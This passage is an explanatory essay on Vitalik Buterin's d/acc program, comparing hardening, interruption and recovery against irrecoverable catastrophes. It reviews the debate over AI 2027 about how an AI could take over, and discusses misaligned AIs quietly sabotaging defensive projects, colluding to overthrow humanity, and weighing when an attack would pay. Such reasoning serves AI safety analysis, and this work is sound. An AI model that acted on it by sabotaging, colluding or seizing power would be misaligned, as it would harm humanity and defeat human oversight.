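# Hardening versus recovery in the d/acc program for defensive technology

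## What hardening and recovery mean, and what d/acc proposes

D/acc is a program for speeding up technologies that favor defense over attack. The name is short for decentralized and democratic, differential defensive acceleration. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the blockchain network Ethereum, proposed it in *My techno-optimism* (2023) and restated it in *d/acc* (2025). Its projects range from air filters and fast vaccines to secure phone chips and tools for checking claims on social media. Most of them aim to make attacks fail. Many other plans for surviving disaster expect some attacks to succeed and put much of their effort into repair. The two approaches differ most on catastrophes that would leave nobody able to make repairs.

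### Three ways to deal with a fire

Hardening means changing a target in advance so that an attack on it fails or does little harm. For example, the owner of an apartment block can harden it against arson by building in concrete, removing flammable cladding and fitting fire doors. Interruption means detecting an attack under way and stopping it before the harm is complete, as when smoke detectors wake the tenants, sprinklers open and fire engines arrive. Recovery means restoring function after the harm. If the block burns down, the insurer pays, builders put up a new one and hospitals treat people with burns.

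The three differ in when a measure acts on the attack, not in when it is bought, since the owner pays for the concrete, the sprinklers and the insurance years ahead. The labels also depend on whose loss is being considered. If a fire guts one apartment but stops at its walls, the rest of the building has been protected even though the tenant's home is destroyed.

| | Hardening | Interruption | Recovery |
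|---|---|---|---|
| Fire in an apartment block | Concrete walls, fire doors | Smoke detectors, sprinklers, fire engines | Insurance, rebuilding, burn treatment |
| Airborne pathogen | Filtered indoor air, vaccination before any outbreak | Early detection, a vaccine developed during the outbreak | Treatment of lasting illness, reopening of schools and factories |
| Computer intrusion | Software and chips without exploitable flaws | Spotting the intruder and cutting off access | Restoring data from backups |

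The fire can also cause losses that none of the three can reverse, such as a tenant's death. An irrecoverable failure is harm after which no one can restore what was lost. For humanity as a whole, the obvious cases are extinction and a permanent loss of human control over the future.

### Why "resilience" blurs the distinction

The usual word for all of this is resilience, but it is too broad because it covers both hardening and recovery. *Developing Cyber-Resilient Systems* (2021), engineering guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines cyber resiliency as the ability to "anticipate, withstand, recover from, and adapt to" attacks and other adversity. Withstanding means carrying on essential functions despite the adversity, as a hardened system does, and recovering means restoring them during and after it. NIST's more detailed list of objectives also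 includes both "prevent or avoid" (the attack never succeeds) and "reconstitute" (restore as much as possible afterward). *Resilience*, a glossary entry from the United Nations office for disaster risk (UNDRR), lists resisting, absorbing, adapting and recovering in one sentence. Engineers use the word in both senses for materials too. *Disaster Risk Resilience* (Graveline and Germain, 2022) reproduces a definition that includes both resisting without breaking and the speed of bouncing back. None of these short definitions has a term for interruption, although NIST's longer list includes limiting damage.

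Some definitions of resilience are broad and others are narrow. *Resilience for a Digital Age*, by the law professors Citron and Eichensehr (2024), collects definitions from several fields. A 2024 US presidential memorandum includes preparing, adapting, withstanding and recovering, while Marchant and Stevens use the word more narrowly, for a "soft landing" after a shock has already done damage. A wall that will not burn would count as resilience under the memorandum's definition but not under theirs. UN terminology has a separate word, "prevention", which the Southern African Development Community's glossary, *Key concepts*, explains as the aim of avoiding harm completely. That is close to hardening, though it would also cover moving people off a flood plain.

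An organization can therefore call itself resilient on the strength of good backups alone. NIST's framework assumes that the adversary will breach the defenses and remain inside for a long time, and it describes prevention as feasible only "under restricted circumstances". This is a sensible starting point for a company or a ministry, because intruders have stayed hidden in real systems for months or years, and because the world outside the victim is still intact when repairs begin. In Ukraine, for example, Citron and Eichensehr recount that the government copied crucial databases to servers abroad in 2022, and Russian attacks on data sites inside the country did not stop the state from functioning. Humanity as a whole has no outside party to keep its backups.

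### The irrecoverability objection

*Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002) is the classic statement of the problem. It sorts risks by scope (personal, local or global) and by whether the victims can endure them. People recover from an endurable disaster or find ways to cope, while a terminal one annihilates or irreversibly cripples them. A brutal world regime that lasts a decade is global but endurable, while a genocide is terminal but local. Bostrom, a philosopher, calls risks that are both global and terminal existential. He argues that humanity learned to manage fires, epidemics and reactor accidents by suffering them and then changing its habits, and that this method fails for existential risks because the first disaster would leave "no opportunity to learn from errors."

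The objection is that recovering and learning from damage both require survivors with the knowledge, means and freedom to rebuild. If an attack removes those people or their freedom to act, spending on recovery does not help against that attack, and the only defense is to prevent it or stop it from succeeding.

Defenses must be much more reliable if a failure is final. Suppose, for illustration, that they have a 1% chance of failing in any given year. If every failure is recoverable, we should expect about one disaster and one rebuilding per century. If a single failure is final, the chance of getting through the century is 0.99^100, or about 37%. Cutting the yearly chance of failure to 0.1% raises that to about 90%.

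In *My techno-optimism*, Buterin observed that version N of a civilization's technology often causes a problem that version N+1 fixes, provided that people work at it. His examples were the clearing of city smog and the healing of the ozone layer. An early reply objected that with superintelligent AI (AI far more capable than humans) there might be only one try. Smog, acid rain and ozone loss had all existed for years before anyone solved them, the commenter noted, but version N of AI might be enough to wipe out humanity fast. Another participant disagreed, arguing that if extra computing power brings diminishing returns, an escaped AI would be only somewhat stronger than the AIs still under control, and people who held most of the computers and weapons could beat it with last year's model. The two disagree about how large an advantage the more capable system would have, which nobody yet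 knows.

Buterin accepts the objection for AI but thinks it applies less to other threats. An artificial pandemic or a nuclear war, he writes, would leave "many islands of civilization", whereas a hostile superintelligence might leave no survivors. He also fears a tyranny that uses AI surveillance to make itself permanent, which would be an irrecoverable failure even if nobody died. An essay published by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET) rejects this line of thought, arguing that humans are not powerful enough to build a weapon that kills everyone and are strong enough to recover from their technical mistakes. The first claim is a forecast about future weapons, and past recoveries cannot support it because none of the disasters that people recovered from was of the kind in dispute.

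### What Buterin proposed

Buterin published the first essay in November 2023, a month after the investor Marc Andreessen's "techno-optimist manifesto" and in the same month that OpenAI's board tried and failed to dismiss its chief executive. He had some sympathy with effective accelerationism, or e/acc, a movement for faster progress in all technologies, but argued that direction matters as well as speed. He credits the idea of favoring protective technologies over dangerous ones to effective altruist writing, where it is called differential technology development. Buterin's version adds a distrust of central power. He objects that too many plans to save the world depend on giving a small group extreme and opaque power and hoping that it behaves well.

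*My techno-optimism* divides defense into four domains, two in the world of atoms and two in the world of bits:

- Macro physical defense covers conventional military protection such as missile interceptors, and also infrastructure that keeps working when supply chains break.
- Micro physical defense, or bio, covers protection against disease: air filtering, far-UVC lamps (ultraviolet light that inactivates microbes and penetrates skin and eyes much less than older germicidal lamps), early detection, tests and vaccines.
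- Cyber defense deals with attacks where reasonable people readily agree on who the attacker is, as when someone breaks into a digital wallet.
- Info defense deals with manipulation and deception, where they often do not agree. Buterin's favorite example is Community Notes, the system on Twitter (now X) that attaches a correction to a post when users from across the political spectrum approve of it.

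The offense-defense balance unites them. It compares the resources needed to attack successfully with those needed to prevent a successful attack. Mountains favor the defender, since a few people can hold a pass against many, while open steppe favors the attacker. Technology can move the balance in either direction, and Bostrom doubted early on that defense would always keep up. He cited an Australian experiment in which researchers, trying to make a contraceptive virus for pest control, accidentally produced a mousepox strain that killed every unvaccinated mouse and half of the vaccinated ones. One strain in one species is weak evidence about human disease, but it shows that engineering can partly undo an existing defense. Some technologies are also hard to classify because, as Buterin concedes, they serve both offense and defense, or shift from one to the other over time.

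Buterin also thinks easy defense makes governments freer. Switzerland has kept a highly decentralized democracy through dangerous centuries partly because its terrain is hard to invade, and the stateless hill peoples of Zomia, in upland Southeast Asia, kept their independence in similar terrain. Where defense is hard, people turn to a strong protector, who may never leave. Likewise, a more secure internet gives states less reason to invade privacy to catch hackers, and quick vaccines reduce the pressure for mandates. The historical examples were picked to fit the argument, and *d/acc* contains a counterexample when it contrasts Swiss defense with "the lords and castles of medieval feudalism". Castles were excellent defenses, but they gave their owners power over everyone outside the walls. Easy defense seems to protect freedom only when ordinary people control it, which is why the program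 also includes decentralization.

### The reproduction number and the pandemic of 2042

*d/acc* opens with a story about how the bio domain might work. A new virus appears in 2042. Within a day of its sequencing, owners of pocket air testers can download an update that detects it, and instructions for a vaccine are weeks away. Most people do nothing at first and rely on the filters and ventilation already in their buildings. Later, about 60% of them follow a simple protocol of putting on a mask when the tester beeps and staying home after a positive test. The virus is gone after two months. Twenty years earlier, it might have been five times worse than Covid.

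The reproduction number, R, is the average number of people whom one infected person infects. An outbreak grows when R is above 1 and shrinks when it is below 1. If R is 2, one case leads to about a thousand new cases in the tenth round of infection. If R is 0.8, a thousand cases shrink to about a hundred over the same ten rounds. To make an outbreak shrink, defenders must prevent more than a fraction 1 − 1/R of infections, so a virus with an R of 4 dies out once they prevent more than three quarters.

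The effects of partial measures multiply if the measures work independently. If clean air halves transmission, R falls from 4 to 2. Masks and isolation that halve it again bring R to 1, and any further reduction makes the outbreak shrink. Hardening against a pathogen can therefore succeed even if many people are still infected. But R is an average, and a virus can keep spreading among people who work or sleep in unfiltered rooms. The story is also fiction. Buterin's 60% figure is a hope, and only measurement can show how much real filters and lamps reduce transmission.

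### Three routes to takeover, and a shortage of time

The 2025 essay also applies the program to AI directly. Buterin asks how an AI would take over the world and gives three answers. It could hack our computers, which calls for cyber defense. It could create a "super-plague", which calls for bio defense. Or it could persuade people to trust it, or to distrust each other, which calls for info defense. He offers no proof that the list is complete, and none of the three threats is matched with macro physical defense. Later that year, he defended much the same view in a reply to AI 2027, a detailed scenario in which AI escapes human control within a few years.

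The criticism that Buterin found most compelling is that the defenses may take too long to build. Critics in AI safety argued that half a century might be enough, but that if human-level AI is three years away and superintelligence another three, accelerating beneficial technology is not enough and someone must also slow down harmful technology. He proposed two stopgaps. The first is legal liability, including for the owners of equipment that an AI takes over, which would push them to secure it. If that proved too weak, he would build into industrial AI chips a means of cutting the world's available computing power by 90–99% for one or two years at a critical moment. He admits that neither would last, since a laptop can probably do in five years whatever a supercomputer can do today. Such a pause delays attackers while defenses are built, so it is separate from hardening, interruption and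 recovery.

### Not pure hardening

d/acc includes interruption and recovery as well as hardening. In its bio passages, *My techno-optimism* calls for a world "hardened" against airborne disease by default, and takes as its model the nineteenth-century water engineers who defeated cholera. It also promises a chain from automatic detection to locally made vaccines within a month, which is interruption. Buterin's fund Balvi has backed research on treating Long Covid, which is recovery.

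The macro domain departs more clearly from the simple picture. Buterin considers resilient physical infrastructure its most underrated technology, ahead of missile defense, because he thinks most deaths in a nuclear war would probably come from broken supply chains rather than from blast and radiation. Tools that let people live without long supply chains would help if missiles did land, as would the self-sufficient settlements on other planets that he mentions as a backup for Earth. Even the cyber domain has recovery tools, such as cryptocurrency wallets that let owners who lose their keys regain access with help from contacts they chose.

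The program favors hardening where Buterin thinks a route of attack can be closed, and keeps some recovery for disasters he expects some people to survive. This division is defensible, and it means the case for d/acc as a defense against the most dangerous AI depends almost entirely on hardening and interruption, the only parts of the program that could help against a threat that would otherwise kill everyone.

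### What different kinds of evidence can show

No single test can settle whether hardening can be relied on that heavily. Theory can specify the conditions under which an attack fails, such as how many separate barriers an attacker must get through, but it doesn't establish that real barriers meet those conditions. History records whole threats that ended, but a threat such as waterborne bacteria doesn't look for a way around the waterworks as a human enemy would.

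Randomized trials measure how many infections a filter or lamp prevents in the buildings where researchers install it. Estimating the effect on a city's R requires a model, as does estimating how early monitoring would catch an outbreak. A mathematical proof about a program can cover every possible input, which testing cannot, but only for the properties that the people who wrote it specified. Attack tests on software and chips can find what they left out. Watching AI systems attack and defend ordinary software comes closer to real conflict between attackers and defenders, but the results go out of date quickly. Persuasion experiments measure how far volunteers change their minds under study conditions, which may not resemble a long campaign against a whole public.

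When a threat can't be recreated safely for a test, researchers have to rely on engineers' assessments, which depend heavily on judgment. Economic analysis addresses the separate question of whether anyone will pay for a defense that works. Case reports of recovery are plentiful but biased, because they exist only for disasters that left people able to write them. They provide good evidence about how societies repair damage they can survive, but almost no evidence about what would follow a terminal disaster.

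## Theory: what it takes to make an attack fail

An attacker who can keep trying needs to succeed only once. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance that all n attempts fail is (1 − p)^n, so the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)^n. Over 100 attempts, that chance is 63% when p is 1% and 9.5% when p is 0.1%. To reduce it to 1%, the defender must stop all but about one attempt in 10,000.

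A bank can tolerate the 63% risk because it can recover from fraud. Some card fraud succeeds every week, and the bank refunds its customers and tightens whichever rule the thieves exploited. It cares about average losses, and it can choose between paying for better defenses and paying for more refunds. Defenders don't have that choice if they can't recover from even one successful attack. They then have to focus on the chance that any attack succeeds, and they have only limited influence over how many attempts there will be.

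### Shared flaws

The formula depends heavily on attempts being independent, but attempts on the same target rarely are. For example, two locks might each have a 1% chance of opening on a single attempt. The first opens at random on one attempt in a hundred, so a hundred attempts have a 63% chance of opening it. The second has a 1% chance of containing a design mistake that lets everyone in, and is otherwise flawless. A million attempts will almost certainly open the first lock but still have only a 1% chance of opening the second, because they all succeed or fail together.

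Much of the appeal of hardening is that a program with no exploitable flaw will still have none after a million attacks, whereas a guard who is right 99% of the time will eventually let someone through. But if the program does have a flaw, every copy has it, and one discovery may let attackers into every phone that runs it.

A series of barriers gives much less protection if one mistake can disable them all. Three independent barriers that each let through 10% of attacks together let through 0.1%. But if there is a 1% chance that a single mistake disables all three, the attacker's chance of success rises to about 1.1%, and a fourth barrier with the same weakness barely lowers it. A defender should look for such a mistake before adding another barrier.

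### The eighteenfold estimate

Buterin's *My response to AI 2027* (2025) contains the most concrete attempt in the d/acc literature to put numbers on stacked defenses. In the pessimistic ending of AI 2027, the takeover scenario he was answering, an AI called Consensus-1 releases a dozen quietly spreading biological weapons in major cities in mid-2030. The weapons infect almost everyone, a chemical spray triggers them, and drones hunt down the few survivors. Buterin accepted the scenario's fast technical progress for the sake of argument, but objected that it gave the benefits to the attacker while everyone else's defenses stayed roughly as they are today.

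He expects the effects of three kinds of defense to multiply. Filters, ventilation and ultraviolet lamps might cut transmission by a factor of 4. Learning of an infection within hours and staying home might cut it by a factor of 3, and strengthening the immune defenses of the airways might cut it by another factor of 1.5. The product is 18, within his stated range of "perhaps 10-20x". He concluded that no existing airborne disease, "even measles", could still spread.

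Measles is a good test because it is among the most contagious diseases known. Epidemiologists usually put its R at 12 to 18 in a population without immunity. An 18-fold reduction would bring that to between 0.67 and 1.0. So the claim holds, but at the top of the range each case still produces one new case and the outbreak doesn't shrink. With a tenfold reduction, the bottom of Buterin's range, R would be between 1.2 and 1.8 and measles would keep spreading. The three factors are also guesses that he offered to show what might be possible. Researchers have tested the clean-air factor in real buildings, and those trials need their own section.

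The combined factor of 18 also holds only if every measure reaches everybody. The following calculation is an illustration and does not appear in Buterin's essay. If a measure cuts transmission by a factor k where people use it, and it reaches a share c of all transmission, the fraction that remains is 1 − c(1 − 1/k). For clean air with k = 4 and c = 50%, that is 0.625, a reduction by a factor of 1.6 instead of 4. At the same coverage, the factor for prompt isolation falls from 3 to 1.5, and the factor for airway immunity falls from 1.5 to 1.2. The three measures together then reduce transmission by a factor of about 2.9.

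| Share of transmission that each measure reaches | Total reduction | R of a pathogen that starts at 3 | R of measles (starts at 12–18) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.9x | 1.04 | 4.2–6.3 |
| 70% | 5.1x | 0.58 | 2.3–3.5 |
| 90% | 11x | 0.27 | 1.1–1.6 |
| 100% | 18x | 0.17 | 0.67–1.0 |

At half coverage, a pathogen with an R of 3 stays just above the threshold, and measles spreads almost freely. Better equipment has a limited effect, because even perfect lamps and filters would only halve transmission if they reached half of it. For very contagious diseases, equipping more rooms matters more than improving the equipment in rooms that already have it.

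The table assumes that each measure's reach is independent of the others, that people mix evenly, and that nobody takes more risks because they feel protected. The independence assumption is probably too optimistic. If the same well-run half of society gets all three measures and the rest get none, the total reduction is only 1.9x, and the pathogen with an R of 3 still has an R of about 1.6. Planners could do better than independent coverage by putting each measure where the others don't reach. If clean air and prompt isolation cover the same half of all settings, they cut transmission by about 1.8x, but if they cover opposite halves, they cut it by 3.4x.

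Hardening that narrowly misses the threshold still helps a lot. One case leads to about 59,000 new cases in the tenth round of infection if R is 3, but only one or two if R is 1.04. A vaccine that would have come too late for the faster outbreak could easily be in time for the slower one, so partial hardening makes an outbreak much easier to interrupt.

### Deterrence by partial failure

Buterin thinks that an all-out biological war waged by an AI would be extremely dangerous whatever people did, and he does not claim that these measures would let humanity win cleanly. He also notes that his biological arguments don't cover mirror life (organisms built from mirror-image molecules) or mosquito-sized killer drones. But he argues that if an attack would probably fail at least in part, that should discourage an AI "that already occupies a powerful position in the world" from attacking at all.

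Suppose, with invented numbers, that an AI values total control at 100 and a failed attempt at 0, since people would then turn on it. If it values its present position at 80, attacking makes sense only if it thinks its chance of success exceeds 80%. Defenders could therefore deter an attack by keeping the AI's estimate below that threshold, even if they couldn't stop 9,999 attempts in 10,000.

The argument for deterrence by partial failure applies to only one kind of attacker, although that is the kind in AI 2027. With the same numbers, an AI that values its position at only 10, perhaps because it expects its developers to replace it next month, should attack when its chance of success is better than one in ten. A terrorist group that wants mass death for its own sake has no comfortable position to lose. And a patient AI could hold off for now and spend the next few years weakening the deterrent.

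Whether the risk of partial failure deters an attacker also depends on what would happen afterward. Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author of AI 2027, reposted the essay with his comments as *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, 2025). He agreed that such defenses could prevent a single decapitating strike and conceded that reality would probably be messier than his scenario, but he doubted that humans would win the war that followed. Even if France had a power grid that no AI could hack, he wrote, it would still have to beat a huge army of robots and drones that Consensus-1 had built in the United States and China. If the AI expects to win the longer war, it has much less to lose from a failed first strike, so the risk of failure deters it much less.

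### Three preconditions

Buterin names three things that have to be true for the countermeasures to protect more than a small community of hobbyists:

- Local authorities, human or AI, run physical security around the world, and they are not all puppets of the leading AI.
- The leading AI cannot hack every other country's or city's defenses and switch them off at once.
- The leading AI does not control the world's information so thoroughly that nobody wants to do the work of defense.

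He thinks control could end up either local or centralized. Some countries have centralized police forces and others local ones, and governments re-equipping for the AI era could "get lazy and all depend on Palantir", the American data-analysis company, or could choose open-source tools developed locally. In the terms used above, he wants independence. An attacker would have to succeed a hundred times against a hundred cities with different security systems, but might need to succeed only once if they all shared a supplier.

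He argues that pessimists about hacking hold two beliefs that are hard to reconcile: that superintelligent AI will be able to do almost anything, and that critical software will remain full of security flaws. If a hundred million copies of a superintelligent AI cannot write code without such flaws for the systems that keep people alive, he writes, superintelligence is much weaker than AI 2027 assumes. This is a fair point against the scenario as written, but it shows only that secure code should be achievable with such AIs, not that anyone with access to them would be on the defenders' side.

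On information, he hopes that a more fragmented media landscape will help, along with personal AI that helps its owner spot manipulation. He adds that not everyone may need to adopt such tools over a short period. If everything important happened within one election cycle, it might be enough for politicians, civil servants and some programmers to have good tools.

The three preconditions must all hold at once, and they are closely connected. An AI that can hack everything also gains control of local police systems and news feeds, and one that has persuaded every government to buy its products doesn't need to hack them.

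### Who would build the defenses

Kokotajlo mainly objects that the defenders in Buterin's picture would not exist. Buterin had written that if the world's strongest AI can cover fields with factories by 2030, the second-strongest can install lamps and filters by then. But in the part of the scenario Kokotajlo had in mind, the leading American company, OpenBrain, and its Chinese rival, DeepCent, have absorbed, partnered with or crushed their competitors by 2028. Both have raced so hard that they failed to make their AIs trustworthy. Almost every wonderful technology of 2029 comes from AIs with the wrong goals, and nobody has learned how to make a personal AI that is "explicitly loyal" to its owner.

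Such an AI could also quietly sabotage defenses. In the discussion under Kokotajlo's post, Tom Davidson, who researches how fast AI might take off, doubted that it could do so unnoticed and proposed a test. OpenBrain's staff would ask their AI for the 50 most promising defensive projects and ask human experts for a separate list. If the experts listed an excellent idea that the AI had left out, that would be evidence of bad faith, and the staff could train the AI to stop holding back. Davidson admitted that a real company would be unlikely to go to this much trouble.

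Kokotajlo replied with an analogy to OpenAI. Many people would like the company to invest heavily in rules that prevent it from accumulating unaccountable power. It does not, and there is no general outcry, because people disagree about what it should do. A hostile AI could likewise fund many showy defensive projects and leave out the few that would stop it. Lukas Finnveden, another AI researcher, thought the analogy understated the pressure on the AI. He argued that employees giving orders to their own AI are more like the US government and all of civil society lobbying OpenAI at once than like a few nonprofits doing so. Kokotajlo granted that the situation would be different at a company whose whole staff distrusted its AI and cared about defense.

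The disagreement is largely about whether the people in charge become suspicious in time. People can find out that a filter doesn't work by testing it themselves, but they have much less evidence to go on when a project was never started. It would therefore help to choose the defensive projects, and start on them, before AIs do most of the research.

### How much a six-month lead is worth

Kokotajlo accepted that a friendly AI close behind the leader could foil any particular plan of attack, but he doubted that it would be close enough. He thought a six-month lead was probably too large, and he would be more hopeful if several American companies stayed within three months of the frontier. Even then, at least one of them would need a trustworthy AI, and he expected the extra work of making one trustworthy to take more than three months. Davidson disagreed, arguing that building infrastructure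 across the physical world takes years for everyone, including an AI trying to seize power, so a defender half a year behind should still have time.

Simple arithmetic shows how the two positions differ. If the abilities of both AIs double every six months, a six-month lead makes the leader twice as capable. If they double every month, the same lead makes it 64 times as capable. In a 2024 podcast interview with 80,000 Hours, a career-advice organization, Buterin said that the ratios between AIs stay fixed when they all grow exponentially at the same rate, but that a small lead widens when the growth rate itself rises. In the worst case, one discovery lets the leader find all the others first. Davidson's argument is strongest for things that require concrete, ships and trucks. It is weaker for hacking and persuasion, where an attack can spread within hours and, if it succeeds, may let the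 attacker take over infrastructure that others have already built.

### Plans that nobody foresaw, and AIs that cooperate

Abram Demski, an AI safety researcher, objected to assessing an AI's possible weapons one by one. In his comment on Kokotajlo's post, he argued that a superintelligence would probably choose a better way of killing people than any that humans can describe in advance. If so, showing that bioweapons, hacking and persuasion might each fail would prove little.

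This objection is stronger against some defenses than others. A vaccine stock protects against particular pathogens, while clean air protects against a much larger class, including pathogens nobody has thought of, provided they travel through the air. The best reply to Demski is therefore to harden whole routes of attack as well as prepare for specific plans. That reply is incomplete because some routes may go unnoticed, and those can't be hardened.

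Demski also questioned whether more companies would mean more independence. Hundreds of companies would still train their AIs with similar methods on similar data, he wrote, and might produce hundreds of AIs with the same faults. The problem of the shared flaw would then apply to the defenders too.

Finnveden argued that if there were several misaligned superintelligences and no trustworthy one, they would have the motive and the ability to overthrow humanity together and divide what they won. Another participant suggested that one of three such AIs might do better by siding with humans in return for, say, 80% of all future resources than by taking a third in an even split with the other AIs. Thane Ruthenis answered that humans could not enforce or verify such a deal, so the AI would betray them once they were no longer useful.

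Davidson still thought that humans had some advantages as partners. They have courts and contracts that they intend to keep using, whereas AIs plotting to break the law have little reason to trust one another's promises, and a single informer could expose the plot. Finnveden favored trying to make such deals but thought it less than 50% likely that humans would offer a large enough share, even if doing so would save them. He also feared that, once AIs became capable enough, humans could no longer judge which of two AIs accusing each other was telling the truth. By the end Davidson agreed that superintelligent AIs would eventually be competent enough to make useful deals and that humans might not be. But he pointed out that an AI content with modest wealth would be cheap to win over.

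Nobody in the exchange had evidence about superintelligent AIs, so these arguments rest on incentives, and readers may reasonably weigh them differently. They suggest that the number of AI companies is a poor measure of safety, and that it matters more whether the companies' AIs would fail in the same way at the same time.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that superintelligent AI could kill everyone, made a simpler complaint without having read Buterin's essay. He wrote that people who expect defensive AI to stay ahead should explain why nobody had already built an AI that talks people out of the delusions that chatbots sometimes encourage. He added that even Covid did not lead to massive investment in defenses against the next pandemic. His examples concern what societies choose to do rather than what is technically possible. But defenses have to be built before they can stop attacks,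 so the examples count against any version of d/acc that relies on people adopting good ideas without money or law behind them.

### When both sides invest more

The balance between attack and defense can shift even when both sides grow stronger at the same pace. Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe's *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (2019) models ground invasions and attacks on software flaws. In both models, when the two sides invest more, this helps the attacker at low levels of investment and the defender at high levels.

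Suppose a program has ten exploitable bugs, and an attacker and a defender each independently have a chance q of finding any given bug. The defender fixes every bug it finds, so the attacker can use a bug only if the attacker finds it and the defender doesn't. For each bug, this happens with probability q(1 − q).

If each side finds only 1% of bugs, the attacker has about a 10% chance of holding at least one usable bug. That chance rises to 61% when each side finds 10% of bugs and peaks at 94% when each finds 50%. It then falls back to 61% when each finds 90%, and to about 10% when each finds 99%. Invasions work in much the same way. An attacker can choose where to cross when two small armies leave long stretches of border empty, but has no gap to use when both armies are very large.

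If this model is roughly right, AI could make software security worse for some years and then much better. Buterin expects something like this. He writes that if only the attacker has a superintelligent bug finder, it will find plenty of bugs in the short term, but once such tools are widely available, developers will find the bugs before they release the code. Wide availability is essential because if the attacker finds 99% of the bugs and the defender only 50%, the attacker is almost certain to have a way in.

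The model also assumes that the number of bugs is fixed and that everyone installs the fixes. In practice, developers use better tools to write more code, and Buterin expects this to continue for components that don't affect security. He thinks the critical parts can be small and stable enough to avoid this. The result also doesn't automatically apply to biology. A program has a finite number of bugs, so a defender could in principle find them all, but there is no comparable list of possible pathogens, and more research on both sides won't necessarily let the defender find every one. Measures that act on all airborne particles avoid this problem because they don't depend on knowing the pathogen.

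### Whether one strong domain can make up for a weak one

In the same 2024 interview, Buterin said that an offensive advantage in one domain is not in itself a failure, because domains that favor defense can compensate. He gave the example that cannons had defeated castles, but he was unsure whether physical warfare as a whole favors attackers more now than it did a thousand years ago. One reader objected that nuclear weapons make physical warfare overwhelmingly favorable to the attacker, and that good cybersecurity does not seem to protect anyone from a pathogen.

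Both can be right, depending on whether the attacker must succeed in several domains or in only one. Suppose an attack on computers would succeed 1% of the time and an attack with a pathogen 50% of the time. If the attacker has to hack a laboratory to make the pathogen, both attacks must succeed, and its chance is 0.5%. Excellent cybersecurity then compensates for poor biological defenses. If the attacker already owns a laboratory, either attack is enough, and its chance is just over 50% despite the excellent cybersecurity.

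An AI that exists only as software on other people's computers is initially in the first situation. It needs labor, money or equipment, and has to hack or persuade someone to get them. A state with a weapons program and an AI that people have already given factories and robots are both in the second. Weakness in one defense also spreads to others more readily than strength does. Hackers who can switch off ventilation systems and air testers also disable some biological defenses, which is why Buterin's preconditions include defenses that an AI cannot hack all at once. If an attacker has several complete routes to catastrophe, overall safety is close to that of the worst-defended route.

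### Buying time

More time would improve many of these odds. If a country expanded coverage of each of the three measures against disease by ten percentage points a year, two extra years would raise coverage from 50% to 70% in the table above, and the total reduction from 2.9x to 5.1x. That would stop a pathogen with an R of 5, but not measles.

The most forceful delay Buterin has proposed, in *d/acc*, is a temporary 90–99% cut in computing power. Industrial AI hardware would contain a trusted chip that lets it run only if it receives signatures each week from three major international bodies, at least one of them without military ties. Because the signatures would not name a device, the bodies could only authorize all the machines or none, which would make it hard for governments to exempt their own armies. The scheme would exclude consumer hardware, and Buterin expects the nuisance of a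 weekly connection to discourage anyone from extending it to those devices.

He argues that merely having the capability would burden developers little until someone used it. He also considers a short delay highly valuable, claiming that a year of "wartime mode" can be worth a hundred years of work under complacency. Covid vaccines make the idea somewhat plausible, but the number is rhetoric. In an actual conflict, he suggests, a cut by a factor of 10 to 100 might decide whether humans defeat a runaway AI, in which case it would interrupt an attack as well as delay one.

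Because the machines need all three signatures to keep running, anyone trying to evade a pause must obtain or forge every one, but blocking a single signature is enough to stop the machines. Each of the three bodies would therefore hold a veto over much of the world economy, which sits uneasily with d/acc's aim of avoiding concentrated power. The lock would also have no effect on powerful chips sold before it existed, so it would have to be in place for years before a pause could cut available computing power by 90%.

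In October 2026, Buterin supported the Chinese company Moonshot AI's decision to leave advanced offensive hacking skills out of its model's training data, according to iProUP's *Vitalik Buterin advierte que la IA ultra regulada podría profundizar la desigualdad*. He wrote that the world needs as much time as possible to check old code and formally verify new code before the most powerful cyberattacks arrive. Faridi's *Ethereum Co-Founder Vitalik Buterin Argues AI Is Undermining Crypto Security Assumptions* (2026) reports that he argued in his November 3 keynote at Devcon, Ethereum's developer conference, that AI is invalidating basic assumptions about security.

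Press accounts of Buterin's position that month differ somewhat. *Vitalik Buterin warnt* (Dobler, 2026) described him as thinking it hopeless to try to slow AI. Five days after the keynote, however, he wrote on X that slower growth in computing power "seems quite net good". *Crypto Bubble Check* (Frances, 2026) quotes the post, which followed local votes on restricting data centers in ten American states. Buterin argued that better algorithms will let today's data centers do within four years, and probably sooner, what larger ones could do in two. The delay would therefore be short, but people could use it to harden the world against cyberattacks and biological threats. Science would lose much less than a year for each year of slower AI, since many other things hold research back. The accounts may be compatible, since someone can believe that a slowdown would be good but won't happen, though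 where they differ, Buterin's own words are the better guide to his position.

Buterin objects to one way of buying time, in which the more careful companies race ahead and use their lead for safety work. His *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026) criticizes a version of this from Scott Alexander, a writer and co-author of AI 2027. Under Alexander's "plan C", companies that take safety seriously widen their lead, pause together when AI becomes truly dangerous, and release a safe system just before the others catch up. Buterin thinks this sounds more thoughtful than the nationalist argument that the good side must win the race, but amounts to the same thing in practice. EconoTimes' *Buterin Says Closed AI Race Could Put Global Power in Few Hands* (2026) summarizes his concern that if several groups adopted the plan, each could come to treat the others' progress as a threat, and the pause would never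 arrive. He would instead spread defensive AI tools widely enough that no organization has a decisive advantage, and physically divide the weights (the numbers that make up a trained AI) of the strongest models between jurisdictions, so that no single organization could easily control them all.

Pace (2026), in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race*, quotes Alexander's reply that a mutual pause including governments was his first choice too. The two men disagree about what careful companies should do if no such pause happens.

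Kokotajlo has since co-written a plan that includes much of what he had told Buterin was missing. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* describes a world that delays superintelligence until 2040, publishes all AI research and allows dozens of companies to catch up with the leaders. Defenders would have well over a decade, and no company would be far ahead. But companies that learn from the same published research might build very similar AIs, and Demski's worry about shared faults would remain.

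## History: cases where hardening ended a threat, and cases where it moved

Cities, carmakers, banks and airlines have all tried to close a pathway, which means making one route of attack fail so reliably that nobody can do serious harm by it. A pathway should count as closed only if harm by that route fell to near zero, attackers did not switch to other targets, and the result lasted.

Some switching by attackers to other methods is acceptable. If terrorists who can no longer seize airliners bomb stations instead, people still die, but probably fewer than if a hijacked plane hit a skyscraper. Switching is no improvement, however, if the new method also causes an irrecoverable failure.

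### Clean water

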